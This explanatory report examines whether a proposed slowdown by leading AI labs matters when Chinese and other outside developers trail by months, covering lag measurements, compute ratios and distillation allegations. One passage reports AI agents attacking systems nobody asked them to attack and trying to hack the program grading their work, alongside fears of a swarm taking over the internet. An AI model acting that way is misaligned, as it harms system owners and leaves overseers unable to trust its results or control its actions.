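# Capable AI Developers Outside the Anglo-American Founder Network

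## The lab heads who favour restraint and the developers outside their circle

On 12 September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. The four belong to a founder network, a small group of lab heads, mostly in the United States and Britain, who know one another personally and have spoken in public about the dangers of what they build. Other organisations can also train models near the frontier, the highest level of AI capability reached at a given time. Some are Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and others, such as Meta and Mistral, are Western companies whose leaders do not belong to the network. If these outside developers continue at full speed, it is far from clear what the four can achieve by holding back.

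### The events of 12 September

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how four AI lab heads spoke in favour of restraint within nine hours. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. In an interview published the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Berkowitz treats Musk's reply as the surprise of the day, although Musk had signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month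 pause.

None of the three replies, as Berkowitz quotes them, specified a speed, a date or a condition. The timing also invited suspicion, because midterm elections for Congress were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. A public promise of safety may have been the industry's best hope of avoiding a crackdown under rules written by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down immediately, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was either a bid for regulatory capture (rules that shelter the companies already on top) or an election stunt.

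### What the lab heads are to one another

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others in 2015. Musk had earlier invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Hassabis co-founded and that Google bought in 2014. Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *一场改变AI格局的决裂*, a Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic. Amodei and Musk had exchanged emails around 2007, when Amodei seriously considered joining SpaceX, according to ifeng's (凤凰网) *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile.

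The lab heads' quarrels began early in their partnerships. Musk was pulling out of OpenAI by 2017 and later fought Altman in court. Amodei left in December 2020 with the colleagues who became Anthropic's founders. Fortune (2026) attributes the split to disagreements about safety, commercialisation and Altman's leadership. According to Daily Sabah, citing Reuters, OpenAI's directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies under him when they dismissed Altman in late 2023, and many OpenAI employees were furious to learn of it. By 2026 the hostility was public. Hagey, in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, reports that Amodei compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. At a summit in India that February, Altman and Amodei stood next to each other but would not hold hands for a photograph.

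A company that slows down falls behind unless its rivals slow down too, so each lab head has to judge whether the others mean what they say. Personal ties can support restraint because people who have worked together for years have more evidence for that judgment than strangers do. They can talk privately, they often share former staff, and they do not need to begin by persuading one another that the technology is dangerous, as they would in most negotiations with outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated in practice, at times running safety tests on each other's models before release (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

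Goldman nonetheless doubts how much leaders who get on this badly will cooperate, and events in early 2026 give her reason to. Amodei had just told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". Anthropic had also revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it did not yet know how to make that model safe. Long acquaintance makes rivals easier to understand, but what these rivals had learned about each other often gave them reason for distrust, so Amodei's plan relies on inspection.

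### Amodei's plan and the employees' statement

In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Two developments changed his mind. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also points to an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he fears that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

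His remedy is pacing, which means running AI development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

1. Each frontier company admits a team of independent evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, and gives them roughly the access that an employee has. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.
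2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement between competitors are legally difficult, so this step needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as each side can verify what the other does. The easiest version would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. Hardest of all would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

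The steps differ in which outside developers they would cover. Embedded evaluators bind only the companies that invite them in or whose governments require them, although a White House accord has since advocated similar arrangements across the industry. Coordination among democracies could include Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral. Only the global step would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, and Amodei admits that it may be much harder to achieve. He also concedes that without it, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, measured as the number of months Chinese developers need to reach the leaders' current level. If democracies slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), therefore combines talks with China with continued American export controls.

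The phrase in Amodei's title came from a short statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. It does not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

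Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Concern about the pace of AI evidently extends beyond the founder network, although a scientist's signature does not commit their employer. By mid-September the number of signatories had grown to 1,386. In a comment posted by then, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, supported the proposal and warned that it works only if countries carry it out together.

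### What a developer can hold back

Restraint here means choosing to train more slowly, or not to release a model or publish a method, because of the dangers. Each of these choices leaves outside developers in a quite different position.

Slower training delays the frontier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect it against theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data.) Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than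 a few months apart. That is fair, but the figure comes from Anthropic, and a competitor can't easily tell a delay for safety from an ordinary one. Embedded evaluators could make the reason for a delay somewhat easier to verify.

A company can instead finish a model and withhold its release, as Anthropic did with the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022. The public then cannot use the model and competitors cannot imitate it. The company can still use it to develop the next one, however, so withholding release need not slow the frontier at all.

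A laboratory that withholds publication may sell a product while keeping secret how it made it. Amodei's model for this secrecy comes from physics. According to VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, a distillation of Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, his hero is Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged fellow physicists to keep it secret. Szilard also drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project. Amodei has likened himself to the Szilard who concluded that, once others knew the blueprint, America had to build the weapon or lose to Nazi Germany, so Szilard's example offers arguments for both secrecy and racing.

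### The outside developers

An outside developer's capabilities depend heavily on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training one large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. These chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, and governments can restrict their sale.

Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Most laboratories in the founder network keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and modify it, possibly removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

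Distillation is a way of learning from a model without having its weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model rarely equals the first across the board, but it can acquire particular skills at far lower cost than by learning them from scratch. A leading company that puts a model on the market therefore also supplies training material to other developers, whether it wants to or not.

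| Developer | Country | Main model or model series | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | No, though many smaller Qwen models are open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM series | Yes |
| Huawei | China | Pangu series | For some models |
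| Meta | United States | Llama, followed by Muse | Llama yes; Muse not at its launch |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | Nova; Ergo (December 2026) | Ergo yes; Nova no |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron series | Yes |

A developer's nationality does not determine whether it releases its weights. Moonshot published the weights of its top model on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and Mistral had done the same in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Alibaba kept its new flagship closed, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Amazon presented its open-weight model Ergo as an American alternative to the open Chinese models, The Rundown AI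 reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

The outside developers also have commercial ties to the network. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business and receives part of what customers pay, and Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry. They count as outside developers because their leaders are not part of the founder network.

### The argument that restraint does not matter

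The sceptical case against the lab heads has four steps:

1. Capable developers exist outside the founder network.
2. They will not hold back.
3. If they do not hold back, the dangerous capability arrives anyway.
4. So the network's restraint does not matter.

Hardly anyone disputes that capable outsiders exist. It is less settled how capable they are, and the size of the lead, in months, determines how soon they would reach the same capabilities anyway. The claim that they will not hold back covers companies with little in common. Berkowitz found nobody in China having a comparable change of heart, and the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Yet Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. A developer may also go slowly because it has no choice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier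 Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is partly that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and partly that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

The third step assumes that outside developers would reach the same point without the leaders' help. But some of their progress is spillover from the leaders' papers, models, outputs or former staff. The more spillover there is, the more a slowdown by the leaders would also slow outside developers, and the weaker the claim that they would get there anyway.

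Even if the sceptic is right on all of these points, the conclusion depends on what "matter" means. If it means preventing the dangerous capability for good, the sceptic's conclusion holds, but Amodei doesn't claim otherwise. In his second essay he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He hopes for delay, and argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment. Anthropic would have to repeat its six-week postponement almost nine times to gain one year.

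Restraint might also change who develops capable AI first and how carefully they do it. Sacks objects, separately from the four-step argument, that a slowdown lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. If he is right, the network's restraint has a large and harmful effect. Amodei agrees that it matters who builds a system, because its danger depends on how its developers train it, what safeguards they test and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that carefully built systems may be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. Mowshowitz counters that a company that stays at the front to set a good example also draws its rivals into a faster race, and he considers the example still woefully inadequate.

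Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in early 2022 to do safety research is a small precedent from inside the network. OpenAI already had similar projects under way and at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get a product out as fast as they could. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by some months, although the rumour then brought OpenAI's launch forward, but it did not prevent the boom. It also helped OpenAI launch first. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT and, according to Daily Sabah, spent about three years catching up.

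## How far behind the outside developers are

In 2026, estimates of how far behind the outside developers were ranged from about two months to about nine, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread comes from which tests and methods analysts used.

### Measuring a lead in months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an outside model's score on some test, find the first day on which a leading company's public model scored at least as high, and count the days since. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A follower's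 lag grows by a day every day and drops when its next model arrives, so an estimate made at a launch shows the follower near its best.

The other method converts today's gap in points into time. It needs a scale that stays usable for years, and single tests rarely do, since a test that defeats every model in one year may be easy for all of them two years later. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are arbitrary: Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The conversion is therefore:

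lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ 14

A 7-point gap translates to a lag of six months, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so a 7-point gain would take 14 months.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. The best public model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5, and the gap of 5.2 points converts to 4.4 months. Counting back to when GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score, on 5 March, also gives 4.4 months. The two methods agree partly by luck. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April, counting back gives 8.5 months and converting the gap gives 10.7, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before. If DeepSeek had launched two days sooner, the conversion would have given eight months.

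The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the leaders' scores are held fixed, Kimi K3 would be about seven months behind at the low end of that interval and just under three months behind at the high end.

The table applies the look-back method to the scores that Epoch had collected by 1 September 2026, taking each outside developer's highest-scoring model.

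| Developer | Model and release date | ECI | First model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (updated), 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.9 months |
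| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 4 June 2026 | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | 14 months |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5, 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 16 months |

Small differences in score can change these lags a lot. The DeepSeek and Meta models each beat GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, by about a tenth of a point. With slightly lower scores, both would have been about eight months behind. Mistral's row is for a mid-sized model released before Mistral Large 4.

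SpaceXAI, whose head endorsed the slowdown, would rank in the middle of this table. Its Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 in August, below Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max and about six months behind the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, but at least two Chinese developers were by then level with or slightly ahead of SpaceXAI, the fourth member of the network.

### Chinese models

Over the longer run, the Chinese lag has averaged seven months. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025. By the summer of 2026, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were four to six months behind on the same index, which is somewhat shorter than the average lag but within the earlier range.

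The most thorough government estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5.

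CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school examinations, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results, weighting the five fields equally, and then rescaled ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about twelve, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. A lag of eight months can therefore separate a model that is unreliable at a task from one that nearly always completes it.

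CAISI is an American agency, so it has an obvious interest in how Chinese models compare. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and to rule out a faulty set-up, it reproduced a score DeepSeek had published. Epoch's independently compiled ECI shows almost the same lag.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. A week earlier, Kimi K3 had come third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according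 to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Some widely quoted figures express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, and the state newspaper China Daily gave "around 3 percent" in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so they don't establish the near-parity they suggest. Kimi K3's ECI score was 3.2% below Claude Fable 5's, which is equivalent to a lag of 4.4 months. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the percentage would fall to 2% but the lag would stay the same.

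### Open-weight models

Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the two lags overlap, though not completely.

In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of three months, or 7 ECI points, behind the best models of any kind. In May 2026 it reported an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points would take almost seven months. Faster progress at the frontier explains part of the difference. The best score rose from 155.1 to 161.7 between mid-December and late April, a rate of about 18 points a year. Even at that rate, 8 points would take a little over five months, which is still more than a month longer than the reported gap.

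Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure from other data. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found open models about 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leading closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up, although the gap between two fitted lines is a weak basis for that forecast.

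Raschka's December figures are the newest. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the frontier, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships had similar lags at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. On this measure, open-weight developers have kept up with a fast-moving frontier for over two years but have not overtaken it.

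The lag is longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's method to cybersecurity tests alone. It finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on those tests, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### What distorts the figures

Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was at its launch range from about two months to 8.5 months. DeepSeek's own results placed it beside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives a lag of 2.2 months, based on the model matching Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI said eight months, and the ECI implies 8.5.

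Tuning to well-known tests probably accounts for some of this. Developers can train on questions that resemble published ones, and they choose which results to advertise. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight whose questions are secret. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a similar pattern within a single field.

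| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Natural science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Natural science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
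| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the familiar software benchmark and by 34 on PortBench, which is unpublished. PortBench also tests a different task, rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, so tuning to the familiar benchmark may not explain the whole difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

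The table also shows that the lag varies by field. DeepSeek's model had caught up in mathematics, as far as these tests can measure, but was far behind in hacking and unfamiliar software work. A general index averages over these differences, and the fields where followers are weakest include some where capable models are most dangerous.

Another problem with the mathematics scores is that an easy test hides differences between strong models. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models from several years on benchmarks typical of each period. On one such set, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. But GPT-4o belonged to OpenAI's previous generation of models. OpenAI had released o1 nine days before DeepSeek V3 came out, and o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for DeepSeek V3.

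All these estimates compare public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leaders hold back a finished model for several months while followers release theirs promptly, the measured lag understates the real one. A company that shows restraint by withholding a model will therefore appear to lose its lead even if it hasn't. Delays by followers make the measured lag overstate the real one. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but published the weights in November, so it was less than 64 days behind.

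A short lag is weak evidence that a follower could have reached the next level first, because a follower can reach an old level with far less compute than the leader first used. By Epoch's estimates, some of them rough, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with about 3.3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nine months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on the ECI after training with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24, roughly an eighth as many. Better algorithms, better data and learning from the leaders could all contribute to the difference.

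The leading developers also benefit from cheaper methods. CAISI found that OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini was nearly as capable as DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro, which was released five weeks later. V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes the resulting pattern, in which costs collapse once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

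### The lead in compute

The American lead looks much larger when measured in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack calls this a multiyear lead and thinks it matters more than the few months' lead in research and development.

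The ratio is smaller between individual companies, because several American laboratories share the national total. Parrack puts one leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio.

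A lead in months measures how far apart developers are now, while a ratio of compute gives some indication of how fast they could advance. A four-month lag alone may suggest that the leaders cannot risk slowing down, but the compute ratio may suggest that they could match China's research effort with a small part of their resources and use the rest for safety. Parrack adds that compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If China devoted half its compute to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over as China.

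Neither conclusion follows from its number alone. A ninefold advantage in compute has so far gone together with a lead of only months, which suggests that following takes much less compute than leading. If followers get much of their progress from the leaders, the leaders' extra compute does little to keep them behind. Parrack's argument relies instead on AI systems now doing more of the research themselves, so that more compute means more researchers as well as more experiments. It also assumes that export controls hold, that China cannot gain by pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, and that the leaders can protect their models from theft and distillation. Parrack concedes that without such protection the American lead is "functionally illusory".

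For the same reason, today's lag is a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose estimating the gap under that scenario in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with domestic compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled models. A six-month lag could result from almost any mixture of the two.

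A shortage of compute could also lengthen the lag directly. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Because the lag grows between releases, a model that is two months behind at release will be eight months behind just before its successor arrives if that takes six months, and 14 months behind if it takes a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

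### A range for December 2026

A reasonable estimate is that the best Chinese and open-weight models are three to nine months behind the founder network's best public models. The low end comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag, and the high end from CAISI's eight-month figure and the results on secret benchmarks. A gap of three to six months seems most likely on broad, familiar tasks, while six to nine is more plausible on hacking and unfamiliar software work. Meta and Amazon were about six months behind when last measured, and Nvidia and Mistral were more than a year behind on their most recent scores.

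This range is a judgement rather than a statistical interval. The low figure rests on one index, and CAISI's estimate is for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek updated in August. Tuning and unreleased models both tend to make the lag look shorter than it is, so if the range is off by several months, the outside developers are more likely to be further behind than closer.

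## What outside developers take from the leaders, and what they make themselves

A developer three to nine months behind the leaders may be repeating their work or mostly doing its own, and a slowdown by the leaders would affect the two cases very differently. The leaders' work reaches outside developers through published methods, the outputs of public models, stolen files and researchers who change jobs. Many outside developers also depend on American chips, which governments can withhold whatever the laboratories do.

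### Published methods

For years the leading laboratories published their methods. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Every competitor can read a paper like that the day it appears, although turning it into a large working model can take months of engineering.

Followers can learn a good deal even when a leader publishes no paper. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards its successes, but it did not disclose the details of its method. Roughly four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good at mathematics. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from trying many that don't, and a company that sells the product can hardly keep that fact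 secret.

Leaders can still hide the details, and they now hide most of them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers advance faster. A company can keep such secrets without anyone's agreement, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with pacing, which requires outsiders to know how fast a company is moving. One compromise is to publish measurements without methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, after OpenAI had released its own.

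### How distillation works

Developers often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, separates this authorised use from covert extraction by outsiders. The procedure is broadly the same in both cases:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as programming, and assembles thousands of tasks that exercise it.
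2. It gives the tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It discards wrong, duplicate or poor answers, sometimes using the teacher as the judge.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. It has the student attempt new problems and rewards good attempts. The teacher can write the problems and grade the results.

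In step 4, the student sees a task x and the teacher's answer y, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher produced. A developer that owns the teacher can also see the probability the teacher gave every other token, and can copy the teacher's internal activity. An outsider usually gets only text, so its student learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

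Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a distillation campaign by the Shanghai developer MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The allegations and the replies

OpenAI said in January 2025, days after R1 came out, that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation on television. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of large distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its next count, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was much higher.

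| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

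Better detection may explain part of the increase. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to research model designs. This is a separate form of spillover, in which a competitor uses a leader's model for its own research and development, and it will become more valuable as models get better at research.

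In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The US agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

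Some of the agencies' details can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out before August 2025. The agencies may mean later updates. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

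Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that earlier American accusations came without evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Ten weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

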